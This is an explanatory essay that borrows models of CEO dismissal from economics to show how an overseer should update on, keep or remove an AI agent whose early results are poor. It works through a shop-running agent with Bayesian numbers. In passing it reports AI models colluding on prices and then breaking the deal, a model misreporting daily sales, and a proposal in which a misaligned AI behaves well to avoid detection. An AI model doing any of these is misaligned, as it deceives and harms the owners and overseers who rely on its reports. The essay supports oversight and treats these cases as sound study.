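# How overseers should update on an AI agent whose early results look poor

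## An overseer's choice and a board's choice

An AI agent is an AI system that takes many actions over time toward a task and has some authority to act, such as by placing orders, setting prices or running code, without asking a person at every step. Its overseer is the person or body that can halt it, keep it on, limit its powers or restore them. An overseer whose agent starts badly has much the same problem as a company board whose new chief executive starts badly. Both have to judge ability from results that depend partly on ability and partly on chance. Economists have worked on the board's problem since the 1980s and have tested their models on data about chief executives, so overseers can borrow from that theory if it fits AI agents.

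Suppose an agent runs a small shop. The owner has given it a starting balance, a list of suppliers and control of the prices. A competent human manager would roughly break even. The agent loses an average of 200 dollars a week for four weeks, much as the agent in Anthropic's *Project Vend* ran an office shop at a loss for about a month. The owner can halt the agent and put a person or another system in charge, or she can keep it on, perhaps with a smaller budget. If she halts it, she will have to decide later whether to restore some or all of its authority.

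Halting an agent stops the losses, but it also cuts off evidence about how well the agent performs. *The Confidence Game* (2026) models a user who learns about an agent only from the outcomes of tasks she delegates to it. An owner who halts the shop agent in week four will therefore keep the opinion she has of it then, which may be her lowest, unless she finds another way to test it.

### Four explanations for a poor start

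The losses may come from bad luck or circumstances, such as roadworks outside the door or a late delivery from a supplier. Luck can have a very large effect in this kind of work. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) had language models run a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with a million dollars in cash. Each model did this three times with the same random seed (the number from which the simulator draws its chance events). GPT-5.6 Sol finished one run with 11.3 million dollars and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. Language models choose their words partly at random, so some of the chance here comes from the agent itself rather than the market.

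Or the agent may have low ability, where ability means the average result it would produce over a long run, measured against a benchmark. *KiranaBench* (Churiwal, Arora et al., 2026) put four models in charge of a simulated Indian general store for three separate months each. One model, gpt-oss-20b, lost an average of 193,411 rupees a month, while an unmanaged shop lost 114,995. It did worse than the unmanaged shop in all three months because it kept paying for goods it could not sell, which looks like low ability. Gemma 4's months ranged from a profit of 37,226 rupees to a loss of 40,762. An overseer who had seen only its worst month could not have told it apart from gpt-oss-20b just by seeing that it lost money.

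Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, define misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent. They contrast it with a mistake, in which the system did not know that its outputs would cause harm. The agent running the shop would be misaligned if it knowingly acted against what its users or developers intended, for example by giving stock away when it knew the owner wanted profit. Shah and colleagues warn that their areas of risk overlap and do not cover everything. Misalignment also does not always lead to a loss. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes three models that ran rival vending machines and began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 ended with the highest average balance, $11,182,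 but that figure does not show whether a real owner would have accepted the methods.

The last possibility is a late-paying strategy, a sound plan whose results are worse than an ordinary plan's early on and better later. For example, the agent may have set low prices for a month to win regular customers. Some early weakness is normal even without such a plan. In *CEO-Bench*, an agent can incur costs immediately and receive the resulting revenue weeks later. In *KiranaBench*, the solvent shops stayed flat early on because they paid for their first goods before selling them.

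These explanations call for different responses. Bad luck is a reason to keep the agent, while low ability is a reason to repair or replace it. Misalignment is a reason to halt it even if profits recover. A strategy that takes time to become profitable is a reason to wait, but only for as long as the plan implies. More than one explanation can be true (a mediocre agent can also be unlucky), so the owner needs to estimate the probability of each.

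### Prior, posterior and likelihood ratio

Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising such probabilities. The overseer's belief before seeing a result is the prior, and her belief afterwards is the posterior. She updates from the prior to the posterior using the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result is under one explanation than under another.

In a simplified case, an agent is either sound or weak. The owner believes that 80 of every 100 agents like hers are sound and 20 are weak. A sound agent loses money in 30% of weeks and a weak one in 60%, so a losing week is twice as likely if the agent is weak (a likelihood ratio of 2). In a given week, 24 of the 80 sound agents and 12 of the 20 weak ones would lose money on average. After one losing week, the probability that hers is weak therefore rises from one in five to 12 in 36, or one in three.

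If the weeks are independent, four losing weeks in a row have a combined likelihood ratio of 16, which raises the probability of a weak agent to 80%. If the same roadworks caused all four losses, the month provides little more evidence than a single week. An observation that is equally probable under two explanations has a ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds between them. So if an early loss is equally likely under low ability and under a strategy that pays off late, the owner needs other evidence to tell them apart, such as whether customers come back.

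*Assessing Managerial Ability* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 2017), a review of how firms judge their executives, describes consistent psychological evidence that people put too much weight on new signals and too little on what they knew before. An owner who ignored the 80 sound agents and looked only at the ratio of 2 would put the chance of a weak agent at two in three after one bad week, when the correct figure is one in three.

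### The shop in numbers

It is better to treat ability as a quantity, because agents do not really come in two kinds. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration.

The shop agent's ability is its average weekly profit over a long run, minus what the benchmark manager would earn. Before opening day, the owner's prior for that ability is a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100 dollars. She therefore sees about a two in three chance that the agent's ability is between minus 100 and plus 100 dollars, and only about a one in twenty chance that it is more than 200 dollars from zero. Each week's result varies by chance around the agent's ability, with a standard deviation of 300 dollars. Over the four weeks, the results average minus 200 dollars a week.

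The noise is three times as large as the spread in ability, which makes bad weeks common. An agent exactly as good as the benchmark would have a week of minus 200 dollars or worse about one week in four. Over four weeks, good and bad luck partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the average falls to 150 dollars (300 divided by the square root of 4). The same agent would still average minus 200 dollars or worse about one time in eleven.

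The agent is probably not as bad as it looks. The observed average is about 2.4 times more probable if the agent's true ability is minus 200 than if it is 0. But the prior made an ability of 0 about 7.4 times more probable than minus 200, so after the bad month 0 is still the better guess, by roughly three to one. The best single estimate lies between the two, and a short formula that weighs the prior against the results gives its exact value.

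The prior mean of 0 is the easiest assumption to dispute, because it supposes that a typical agent matches the benchmark. In *CEO-Bench*, all 16 models finished below a simple rule-based strategy. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) found that 3 of 16 frontier models beat a fixed buying rule. An owner whose benchmark was a well-tuned rule like these should start with a prior mean below 0, and the same bad month would then leave her with a lower estimate.

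### What the two problems share

Hermalin and Weisbach set out a simple version of the board's problem, and each part of it has a counterpart for the overseer. Shareholders decide how closely to monitor, and hire a chief executive from a pool of candidates who look alike. They see a noisy signal of the executive's ability, and either keep the executive or pay to draw a successor from the same pool. In models of this type, ability is the profit the firm can expect under that person. The board dismisses the executive if the firm would be worth more under a successor, after subtracting the cost of the change.

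| Part of the problem | For a board | For an overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Signal of ability | Profits and stock returns | Weekly profit, task scores, error counts |
| Cost of dismissal | Severance, disruption, a search | Handover, lost working knowledge, testing a replacement |
| Successor | Another executive from the same pool | Another agent, a person or a fixed rule |

What a board treats as a cost of dismissal may not be a cost to shareholders. Boards fire about 2% of Fortune 500 chief executives each year, according to The Fiscal Times' *The Cost of Entrenchment* (2011). Taylor, in *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, can match a rate that low only if the average board behaves as if replacing the chief executive costs shareholders at least 200 million dollars. Taylor attributes most of that sum to entrenchment, meaning anything that keeps a manager in place when the people the manager serves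 would gain from the manager's removal. One source is bargaining power over who joins the board, which Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, trace to the executive's perceived ability relative to potential successors. A shop agent does not pick its overseer, but it could still become entrenched if the staff have built their routines around it or the person who bought it does not want to admit a mistake.

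### Where the match fails

Most of the differences between an overseer's choice and a board's choice arise because a chief executive is one person, while an agent can run as many copies at once. If the owner had ten similar shops and put a copy in each for the same four weeks, she would have forty weekly results instead of four. The noise in the average would fall from 150 dollars to about 47, provided that chance affected each shop independently.

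Developers can also rerun an agent in the same situation. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) gave each of eighteen models five separate attempts at the same simulated year. *CEO Arena* (2026) has language models run competing companies, then replaces each model with a rule-based chief executive in the same seat with the same seeds, so that the difference in results can be attributed to the replacement. A board cannot find out what last year would have looked like under someone else. However, reruns need a simulator, and results from a simulated shop are informative only to the extent that it resembles the real one.

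Reruns may help an overseer judge an agent's values as well as its ability. *Friend or Foe* (2025) summarises a proposal to give a possibly misaligned AI many tasks without revealing which are real and which are tests. A misaligned system either eventually reveals its misalignment or behaves well to avoid detection. This result depends on the system having imperfect recall, a condition a board can hardly impose on an executive.

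Working records can also show why an agent lost money. Churiwal and colleagues analysed all 360 simulated days of their shops and traced each loss to a specific action, such as buying the same goods from two suppliers. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* found that models often wrote a relevant diagnosis in their notes but did not change their purchases in time. Profit alone would not reveal this, and an agent that sees the problem but fails to act needs a different repair from one that never sees it. The overseer should prefer the software's records to the agents' own accounts, since in *KiranaBench* the cashier role, played by LFM2.5-8B-A1B, misreported the day's sales on 27% of days.

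An overseer can repair an agent with new tools or instructions, or replace its underlying AI model. Anthropic did all of these in the second phase of its shop experiment, described in its *Project Vend* (2025), and weeks with a negative margin largely disappeared. The standard board model fits neither option well. It assumes that ability stays fixed, but a repaired agent is somewhat different from the one that produced the old results. It also assumes that the successor comes from the same pool as the incumbent, but a newer AI model may come from a better pool.

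The remaining difference makes the overseer's position worse, because a flaw in an agent's values may be present in every copy. When Anthropic put an AI manager over its AI shopkeeper, the manager had many of the same blind spots, because both ran on the same model. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides AI errors into bias, the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal, and variance, which is inconsistency from one attempt to the next. Averaging results across ten copies reduces the variance but not the bias. So the owner with ten shops learns faster, but if the fault is in the agent's values, all ten copies have it, and replacing one with another won't fix it.

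### An old literature and a new one

Hermalin and Weisbach cite more than a dozen studies linking poor performance to executive turnover. They judge the data consistent with learning models but concede that other explanations remain possible. One is that boards commit to firing executives after bad results to deter shirking. It is unclear whether such a threat would matter to an AI agent. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) builds a principal-agent model of long-lived AI agents but explicitly does not claim that the agent wants to keep its post.

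Using board models for AI agents is new, and no published work appears to apply them in full, though separate lines of work supply parts. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) applies agency law and economics to AI and finds that the conventional remedies are limited in that setting. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, describe the legal use of principal-agent theory for AI as still at an early stage. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, ask when to delegate to an AI whose values, accuracy and range of available actions are all uncertain.

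*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) is the closest work to the shop owner's problem, and models both the takeover and the later return of autonomy. Its review of earlier research covers failures in language models, human-AI delegation and cyber risk, but cites no model of chief executive turnover. In two sets of agent records, Yan, Roze and colleagues find that knowing about earlier errors improves the prediction of later ones. The standard board model assumes that results are independent of one another for a given level of ability, so an overseer who applies it to an agent whose errors cluster will treat a run of bad weeks as stronger evidence of low ability than it is.

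## How much each result should change the estimate of ability

The shop's owner has a prior of 0 and sees an average result of minus 200 dollars. How far she should move her estimate towards that result depends on how much she trusts each number. Economists calculate this with the normal learning model, which entered the study of management through research on pay.

*A Theory of Wage Dynamics* (Harris and Holmstrom, 1982) explains why pay under wage contracts can rise with experience even among equally productive workers. *CEO Wage Dynamics* (Taylor, 2010) describes the mechanism, in which a worker with enough bargaining power can use good news about his ability to get a raise and can block a cut after bad news.

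Holmstrom (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, which first appeared in 1982, showed that learning about ability also affects how hard people work. The manager's contract does not tie pay to output, but employers base next year's wage on their latest estimate of her ability, so she has a reason to make this year's results look good. *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* (2018) restates the assumption that neither she nor the employers know her ability and that both hold the same bell-shaped prior about it. Employers work out how much effort to expect and subtract it from the results. Her effort therefore does not mislead them, but she has to make it anyway, because they will subtract the expected amount whether she does or not. An overseer who knows that an agent does better when someone is watching has to make a similar subtraction.

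Hermalin and Weisbach (1998) applied this kind of learning to company boards. In their model, results also affect how closely the board monitors the executive in future, because the executive's bargaining power over board seats depends on the updated estimate. An executive with a good record can therefore win a less independent board, which monitors less effectively. Similarly, if the shop owner stopped checking the stock after a good month, her later estimates would rest on poorer evidence.

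### The updating rule

Let a be the agent's ability. The owner's prior for a is a bell curve with mean m, and each week's result equals a plus noise that averages zero. The prior has precision τ, and each week's result has precision η. Precision is 1 divided by the variance (the square of the standard deviation), and it measures how much information the prior or a result contains.

Bayes' theorem makes the posterior at each value of a proportional to the height of the prior there, multiplied by the probability of the results if a were the true ability. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. For n independent results with an average of x, the sum is, apart from a constant:

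−½τ(a − m)² − ½nη(x − a)²

This is the logarithm of another bell curve. Its peak is where the slope is zero, so τ(m − a) + nη(x − a) = 0. Solving for a gives the owner's new estimate:

posterior mean = (τm + nηx) / (τ + nη)

The precision of the new estimate is τ + nη, the precision of her earlier estimate plus the precision added by the results. Hermalin and Weisbach give the same two formulas in their 2017 review.

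For the shop, the prior's standard deviation of 100 dollars and the weekly noise of 300 dollars give variances of 10,000 and 90,000, so the prior contains as much information as nine weeks of trading. After n weeks, the results get a weight of n / (n + 9) and the prior gets the rest.

After four weeks, the weight on the results is 4/13, or 0.31. The estimate is minus 62 dollars a week, with a standard deviation of 83, and the owner should put the chance that the agent is worse than the benchmark manager at about 77%. If the shop kept losing an average of 200 dollars a week until week 16, the weight would rise to 0.64. The estimate would fall to minus 128, with a standard deviation of 60, and the chance that the agent is worse than the benchmark would rise to 98%. The average loss is the same in both cases, but bad luck is much less likely to explain 16 weeks of it than four.

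The estimate depends heavily on the prior and on the number of results. If the owner knew less about agents of this kind and gave her prior a standard deviation of 200 dollars, four weeks of results would raise the weight on results to 0.64 and lower the estimate to minus 128 dollars. If she kept the standard deviation at 100 dollars but expected a typical agent to fall 100 dollars short of the benchmark, her estimate after the same four weeks would be minus 131 dollars. If she kept her original prior but had forty independent results from ten copies of the agent, also averaging minus 200 dollars, the weight would be 0.82 and the estimate minus 163 dollars.

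Many agents do tasks that either succeed or fail, and for these Hermalin and Weisbach describe a version in which ability is the probability of success. A convenient prior is the beta distribution, whose two parameters work like counts of earlier successes and failures. Suppose an overseer's prior is equivalent to eight successes and two failures, and the agent then succeeds at one of four tasks. Adding the new counts gives nine successes in 14, so her estimate drops from 80% to 64%, which is a much better guide to the agent's ability than its raw success rate of 25%.

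### What follows if ability is constant

The same rule can be written as a weekly correction:

new estimate = old estimate + K × (result − old estimate)

K is the fraction of the gap between a new result and the owner's current estimate by which she should move that estimate. In the shop, K is 1/10 for the first week's result, 1/13 for the fourth and 1/25 for the sixteenth. A week that comes in 800 dollars below her estimate should lower it by 80 dollars if it is the agent's first week, but by only 13 dollars if it is the fifty-second. A gap of the same size moves the estimate less in later weeks because the owner already has more evidence.

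The formula also gives all past results equal weight, so in December a bad week in January counts as much as a bad week in November. An agent that starts badly and recovers gets the same final estimate as one that starts well and declines, provided their totals match.

That may seem wrong to anyone who has managed people. Most of the literature, including Hermalin and Weisbach's 1998 paper, assumes that ability never changes, and the result depends on that assumption.

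### What follows if ability drifts

Holmstrom also considered ability that follows a random walk, which means it changes by a random amount each period and each change persists. Jenter and Lewellen (2020), in *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, apply this to boards and define ability broadly enough to include the match between executive and firm. Ability can therefore change when the firm or its market changes, even if the executive does not.

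Suppose the shop agent's ability changes by a random amount each week, with a standard deviation of 20 dollars. Before looking at a new result, the owner adds the variance of that change, 400, to the variance of her estimate. She then updates as before. The larger variance makes her put more weight on the new result and less on everything older. If V is the variance of her estimate after last week's result, that result counts V / (V + 400) times as much as this week's. If the agent's ability didn't change, the two results would count equally.

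Over time, the uncertainty that each shift adds comes to equal the uncertainty that each result removes. K then stops falling and settles at about 0.0645, which solves K² / (1 − K) = 400 / 90,000. From then on, each result counts about 6.5% less than the one after it. A result ten weeks old has about half the weight of the newest, one 16 weeks old about a third, and one a year old about 3%. The standard deviation of the estimate levels off near 76 dollars.

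The table compares the two cases. Each cell gives the estimate in dollars a week, with its standard deviation in brackets.

| Weekly results | Constant ability | Drifting ability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks averaging −200 | −62 (83) | −65 (88) |
| 16 weeks averaging −200 | −128 (60) | −146 (78) |
| 16 weeks averaging −200, then 16 at 0 | −78 (47) | −49 (76) |
| 16 weeks averaging 0, then 16 at −200 | −78 (47) | −133 (76) |

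These estimates assume that results are constant within each block. Drift of this size makes almost no difference in the first month, so an owner who has to decide in week four can ignore it. By week 32 it matters a lot. The agent that recovered and the agent that declined have the same average, but their estimates differ by 84 dollars when drift is included.

Drift in ability also affects how long an overseer should keep monitoring an agent. Hermalin and Weisbach argue in their review that monitoring an established chief executive is worth less than monitoring a new one, because there is less left to learn. That holds if ability is constant, but if it drifts, the owner is almost as uncertain in the agent's third year as she was in its fifth month, so monitoring remains worthwhile.

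### How boards treat old results

Jenter and Lewellen tested which version fits how boards behave. Their sample included every chief executive in a database of large and mid-sized American companies from 1993 to 2011, except those with missing data or fewer than three years of results. This left 4,963 terms at 2,977 firms, covering 23,399 years in office and 2,727 departures. They measured performance by stock returns relative to the firm's industry, scaled by how volatile those returns were.

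Firms rarely admit to firing executives, so earlier studies used press reports and the executive's age to sort departures into forced and voluntary ones. They typically classed between 13% and 21% as forced. Jenter and Lewellen asked instead how many departures would not have happened if performance had been good. They call these departures performance-induced.

Their simpler method assumes that poor performance causes none of the departures among the top tenth of performers, and it attributes any turnover above that group's rate to poor performance. About 8% of executives in the top tenth leave each year, compared with about 18% in the bottom tenth. The excess averages 4.4 percentage points of a total turnover rate of 11.7%, so the method attributes 38% of all departures to poor performance.

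The other method combines two probit models, which are regressions that convert a weighted sum of factors into a probability. One model is for departures that become less likely as performance improves, and the other is for departures unrelated to performance, such as ordinary retirements. An executive leaves if either model produces a departure, and the two are estimated together to best fit all the observed departures. When Jenter and Lewellen tested the method on 500 simulated samples of about the same size as their real one, its average estimate of the effect of performance was close to the true value. On the real data, it estimates that 55% of departures are performance-induced. The simpler method gives a lower figure partly because it counts no performance-induced departures among the top tenth of performers, where some probably occur.

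The coefficients in the two-probit model correspond to the weights in the learning model, so they also show how much weight boards give to each past year. If ability is constant, those weights should be equal. Jenter and Lewellen found a coefficient of −0.21 on performance one year before the departure year and −0.06 on performance three years before it. The coefficients are negative because better results make a departure less likely. The year-to-year differences were statistically significant. When they added a fourth year, its coefficient was −0.01, too small to distinguish from zero, so boards act as though results from four or more years ago contain almost no information.

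They then checked whether boards react less to new results as boards get to know an executive, by estimating the coefficients separately for seven bands of time in office. The coefficients showed little or no decline over at least the first ten years, and many were larger in years 7 to 11 than in years 2 to 4. There was some sign of a decline after year 11, but the estimates were imprecise. Departures due to performance also stayed common, at 7.0% in the second year in office and 5.3% a year from the seventeenth year on.

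Jenter and Lewellen conclude that the constant-ability model does not fit, but that a model with large and frequent changes in ability might. The changes would have to be very large. A fall from 0.21 to 0.06 over two years means that each year's result counts a little over half as much as the following year's. With that ratio, the long-run formula above implies that the yearly change in ability has a standard deviation nearly two thirds that of the noise in a year's result.

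Jenter and Lewellen (2017), an earlier version of the paper, also compares executives with ordinary employees. Turnover among ordinary employees peaks after three to six months and then drops quickly, which suggests that employers learn about them much faster. But the same contrast could arise if replacing a chief executive is costly, because a board would then wait for more bad news before acting.

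### Other reasons for discounting old results

One of Jenter and Lewellen's reasons for caution is that some executives leave by choice after bad results, while the learning model covers only dismissals by the board. To check this, they repeated the test on departures that the older method classifies as forced. The coefficients shrank from −0.29 to −0.08 over the same two years, so voluntary exits are probably not the main explanation.

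If boards dismiss executives partly to deter shirking (which economists call moral hazard), they might do best to act on recent results even if they had nothing left to learn about ability. We don't yet know whether a moral-hazard model can match all the patterns in the data.

Directors know things that outsiders do not, which could make the coefficients on older results too small. An executive who kept his job after a terrible year probably had something in his favour that never showed in the share price, such as a convincing plan he presented to the board. His bad year will then seem to have counted for little, when in fact other information outweighed it at the time. But private information can't explain why boards stay sensitive to new results after ten years, because it should help them reach a settled view sooner.

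The test measures how boards behave, and they may behave badly, an explanation that matters more for an overseer. The psychological evidence in Hermalin and Weisbach's review suggests that people overrate recent news. If directors do this, they would give old results less weight over time even if ability never changed. An overseer should therefore not adopt the boards' rate of discounting without evidence that her own agent changes that fast.

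Other studies find signs that people do learn about executives over time. Taylor reports that a firm's share price becomes less volatile the longer its chief executive has been in office, as it should if investors become surer of the executive's ability. Minutti-Meza, Nanda and Xu (2020), in *Big Shoes to Fill*, studied 2,073 departures at American companies between 1993 and 2017. They found that boards are quicker to dismiss a poor performer if the firm did well before the executive arrived, and that this effect of earlier results fades steadily with time in office. They read the fading as a sign of learning. The fading is consistent with constant ability, since new evidence gradually outweighs the old, but also with drifting ability, so it does little to show which model is right. Taylor's finding is harder to reconcile with the idea that boards never become surer.

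Boards also respond to evidence other than returns. Jenter and Lewellen studied 412 chief executives who were in office at the end of a period of misconduct, such as false accounting, that later came to light. Misconduct raised the yearly probability of a performance-induced departure from 6.2% to 16.5%. But it had no significant effect when performance was very high, and they infer that boards will forgive misconduct if results are good enough. An overseer who treated an agent's misconduct as just another low score would make the same mistake, because enough profit could cancel it out. She needs to estimate separately whether the agent is misaligned.

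### Which case an AI agent resembles

No published study appears to have estimated how fast an AI agent's ability drifts, so the weight given to each result has to be based on reasoning about the models. An agent's ability is more nearly constant than any executive's if its underlying model, tools and instructions stay the same. People gain experience and lose interest, but a frozen model that meets the same situation in week 30 as in week 1 will choose from the same actions with the same probabilities. If the setting is also stable, as in a simulated shop with fixed rules, the owner should give every result equal weight and let her estimate settle as results accumulate.

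Real shops are less stable. A competitor may open across the street, or customers may learn how to talk the agent into discounts. The frozen model would then suit the shop less well, which counts as a fall in ability under Jenter and Lewellen's broad definition. An agent that keeps notes from week to week also changes, because it works from different information each time. Its notes may contain errors as well as lessons.

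Boards appear to discount old results more slowly than a drift of 20 dollars a week would justify. At their apparent rate, the owner would give a year-old result about half its original weight, which corresponds to a drift of less than 4 dollars a week. Whether an agent changes faster than that depends mostly on how often someone alters it or its surroundings.

Changes to an agent also tend to come all at once, on a date the owner knows. For example, an agent might run unchanged for four months and then get a new accounting tool. It would be better to treat its ability as constant before and after the change, and widen the uncertainty in the estimate once when the tool is added, than to assume that ability drifts randomly.

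Suppose the owner makes such a change after 16 weeks at minus 200, when her estimate is minus 128 with a standard deviation of 60. She doesn't know whether the tool will help or hurt, so she gives its effect a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 80 dollars. The variances add up to 10,000, which returns the standard deviation of her estimate to its opening-day value of 100. Each old result now counts 36% as much as a new one, so the 16 weeks of losses count as much as about six new weeks would. The next week's result will move her estimate by a tenth of the gap between that result and her estimate, compared with about a twenty-sixth without the change.

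Her best guess is still minus 128, because uncertainty about the tool is no reason to expect an improvement. If tests of the tool suggested a gain of 50 dollars a week, she could raise the estimate to minus 78. Otherwise, only better results from the agent should raise it. This rule keeps her from discarding a bad record every time someone edits the agent's instructions, which is a tempting mistake. A small edit justifies only a small increase in uncertainty, so most of the record should still count.

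Replacing the underlying model is a larger change, so the owner should begin with a new prior based on what she knows about the new model. The old results are still evidence about the shop, just as Minutti-Meza and colleagues treat a firm's earlier performance as evidence about the firm. If two quite different models both lost 200 dollars a week there, she has more reason to suspect the location or the rent.

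The owner can't easily detect drift from the shop's accounts alone. A drift of 20 dollars a week would typically make the average results of two consecutive 16-week periods differ by about 65 dollars, but chance alone would typically make them differ by about 106. She would learn more by giving the agent the same set of simulated weeks every month and comparing the scores. If those scores hold steady while the shop's profits fall, the agent has probably not changed, and she should look for the cause in the shop.

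## How low the estimate must fall before removal

The shop owner estimates her agent's ability at minus 62 dollars a week after four bad weeks and at minus 128 after sixteen. To decide whether to keep the agent, she has to compare those estimates with what a replacement would earn and what switching would cost.

### The basic rule

Suppose she expects a successor to match the benchmark manager, which gives it an expected ability of 0. Changing over would cost 5,000 dollars in handover, testing and lost working knowledge, and at either date she has 50 weeks of trading ahead of her. If m is her estimate of the incumbent's ability, she can expect 50m from keeping it and minus 5,000 from replacing it. Replacement is better when:

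50m < −5,000, or m < −100

The removal threshold is the estimate of ability below which replacing the agent is better than keeping it. It equals the successor's expected ability minus the weekly share of the replacement cost, which here is 0 − 5,000 / 50 = −100 dollars a week. After four weeks, the agent's expected shortfall over the next 50 weeks is about 3,100 dollars, less than the 5,000 dollars it would cost to replace it, so the overseer keeps it. After sixteen weeks, the expected shortfall has grown to 6,400 dollars, which exceeds the replacement cost, so the overseer replaces it.

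Hermalin and Weisbach derive the same rule for a board.

Because the owner gives early results little weight, only a very bad start would justify early removal. Her agent would have to lose an average of 325 dollars a week over four weeks to reach the removal threshold, but only 156 a week over sixteen weeks or 117 a week over a year. If it lost 200 dollars every week, it would reach the threshold in week nine.

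The owner can calculate before opening day how much the right to replace an agent is worth. A single review at week 16 has about an 11% chance of leading to removal and is worth about 200 dollars to her on average. If she held the review at week four instead, the chance would be only about 4% and the review would be worth about 40 dollars. Hermalin and Weisbach prove that, in general, the option to replace is worth more when the signal is more precise, and that its value falls to zero as replacement becomes prohibitively expensive.

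A board that seeks more precise information also has to pay its executives more, because candidates who expect close scrutiny will want compensation for the risk of dismissal, which would lose them status and might force them to move house. In Hermalin and Weisbach's simple model, shareholders therefore do best with either the most precise signal available or the least precise one. An AI agent does not ask for higher pay, so its overseer has to weigh only the direct cost of tests and records.

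### The value of waiting

The basic rule treats the decision as final, but an owner who keeps the agent this week can still replace it next month. The value of waiting is what she gains by keeping that choice open until more results arrive. Economists analyse such choices as real options, by analogy with financial contracts that give a right to buy or sell later.

Suppose two agents both have an estimated ability of minus 110. One is a newcomer that averaged minus 358 dollars over its first four weeks, and its estimate has a standard deviation of 83. The other has run for three years with constant ability, and its estimate has a standard deviation of 23. The basic rule would remove both, but suppose the owner can also wait four weeks and then decide for the remaining 46 weeks.

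| Expected result over 50 weeks, in dollars | Newcomer | Three-year incumbent |
|---|---|---|
| Replace now | −5,000 | −5,000 |
| Keep for all 50 weeks | −5,500 | −5,500 |
| Wait four weeks, then decide | −4,730 | −5,400 |

Waiting four more weeks costs an expected 440 dollars with either agent. Four more results will typically move the newcomer's estimate by about 40 dollars, with an almost even chance that it ends up good enough to save the cost of replacement. The incumbent's estimate will typically move by less than 4 dollars, so the owner would learn almost nothing by waiting.

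If the owner can delay the decision once, by four weeks, the newcomer's threshold falls to about minus 121, while the incumbent's stays at minus 100. The newcomer's threshold would fall further if she could keep extending the trial. This difference between the two agents assumes that ability stays constant. If ability drifts by 20 dollars a week, as in the earlier example, the owner never becomes that sure of the incumbent's ability, and she would have almost as much reason to delay removing it as to delay removing the newcomer.

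An untried successor is worth somewhat more than its average ability suggests, because its ability is also uncertain and the owner can replace it if it turns out to be bad. *Succession* (Geelen and Hajda, 2026) includes this effect in a model of a board that learns about its chief executive from cash flows and about a designated successor from that person's work. The board can promote the successor, hire from outside or replace the successor with a new one, and it faces the same choices again after every change.

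When appointing a chief executive is expensive, a board may do best to leave an interim in charge while it learns more about a potential successor, because a mediocre appointment would probably lead to another expensive replacement soon. Geelen and Hajda therefore argue that delays and missing succession plans can be sensible, and they cite a survey in which 49% of boards could not have named a permanent successor if required. Careless boards would give the same answer, so the survey does not show whether the boards were being sensible or careless.

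### When dismissals should happen

If the owner ran 1,000 agents drawn from her prior, about 1 would have an estimate below minus 100 after the first week. The number would be about 36 after four weeks, 79 after nine, 106 after sixteen and 139 after a year. It rises slowly at first because one week of results is weak evidence about any agent. It rises fastest in the third and fourth weeks, then slows as she identifies most of the weak agents and becomes surer of the others. Dismissals should therefore rise early in an agent's tenure and fall later.

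*Executive Job Matching* (Huang, 2016) tests this prediction with a model in which an executive and a firm are either a good match or a bad one, and they part when their belief that the match is good falls to a cutoff. The departure rate peaks at three to four years in office, both in the simulated data and in a hand-collected sample of American executives. Doubling the noise in the model cuts turnover by 65% and makes the early rise in departures last two years longer. Similarly, if the shop's weekly standard deviation were 600 dollars instead of 300, a steady loss of 200 dollars a week would take 36 weeks to reach the threshold instead of nine.

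Jenter and Lewellen find a much weaker pattern. Forced departures, as the usual method classifies them, fall from 4.6% a year in the second year in office to 1.0% from the seventeenth year on. But that method counts most departures near retirement age as voluntary, and long-serving executives tend to be old. The departures they attribute to poor performance decline much more slowly, with no peak in years three and four. The evidence from boards for an early rise is therefore mixed, though the rise makes sense in theory.

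### What the rate of firing reveals

How often overseers remove agents can also indicate what they think removal costs. Suppose many shop owners had the same prior, reviewed their agents at week 16 and removed only 2% of them. With a threshold of minus 100 dollars a week, they would have removed about 11%, so their threshold must be near minus 164, which implies a cost of about 8,200 dollars over 50 weeks. If the invoices for removal came to 5,000 dollars, the other 3,200 would measure the owners' reluctance to act.

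Taylor applied this reasoning to company boards in 2010, with a much more detailed model. Each year, the model's board sees the firm's profitability relative to its industry and an additional signal representing everything else directors know, such as changes in market share or new projects. Taylor looked for the firing costs that would make the board's decisions match the data.

According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, Taylor took departures between 1970 and 2006 from *Forbes* lists of executive pay, then read *Wall Street Journal* reports to judge which were firings. The model matches the firing rate of about 2% a year only if directors see firing as very expensive.

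Some of that expense is real, because severance, search fees and disruption reduce the firm's profits. The rest comes from entrenchment, such as directors' reluctance to lose an ally or go through a stressful dispute. Huang quotes Taylor's estimates that the perceived cost is 5.9% of the firm's assets and the real cost is 1.3%. On those figures, boards act as if firing costs about four and a half times what shareholders pay.

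The dollar amounts are less certain. Taylor's summary gives a perceived cost of at least 200 million dollars, while Knowledge at Wharton gives 1.3 billion, of which 300 million is real. The gap may reflect different firm sizes, since 1.3 billion is 5.9% of about 22 billion dollars in assets and 200 million is 5.9% of about 3.4 billion. The real cost is a little over a fifth of the total in both versions.

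Taylor's model predicts that, without entrenchment, boards would fire 13% of chief executives a year and shareholder value would rise by 3%. Yearly profitability would rise by only 0.5%, because bad executives would still do damage before the board recognised them, and firms would pay the real costs of turnover more often. Boards already remove the worst executives, so most of the extra firings would be of bad but not terrible ones.

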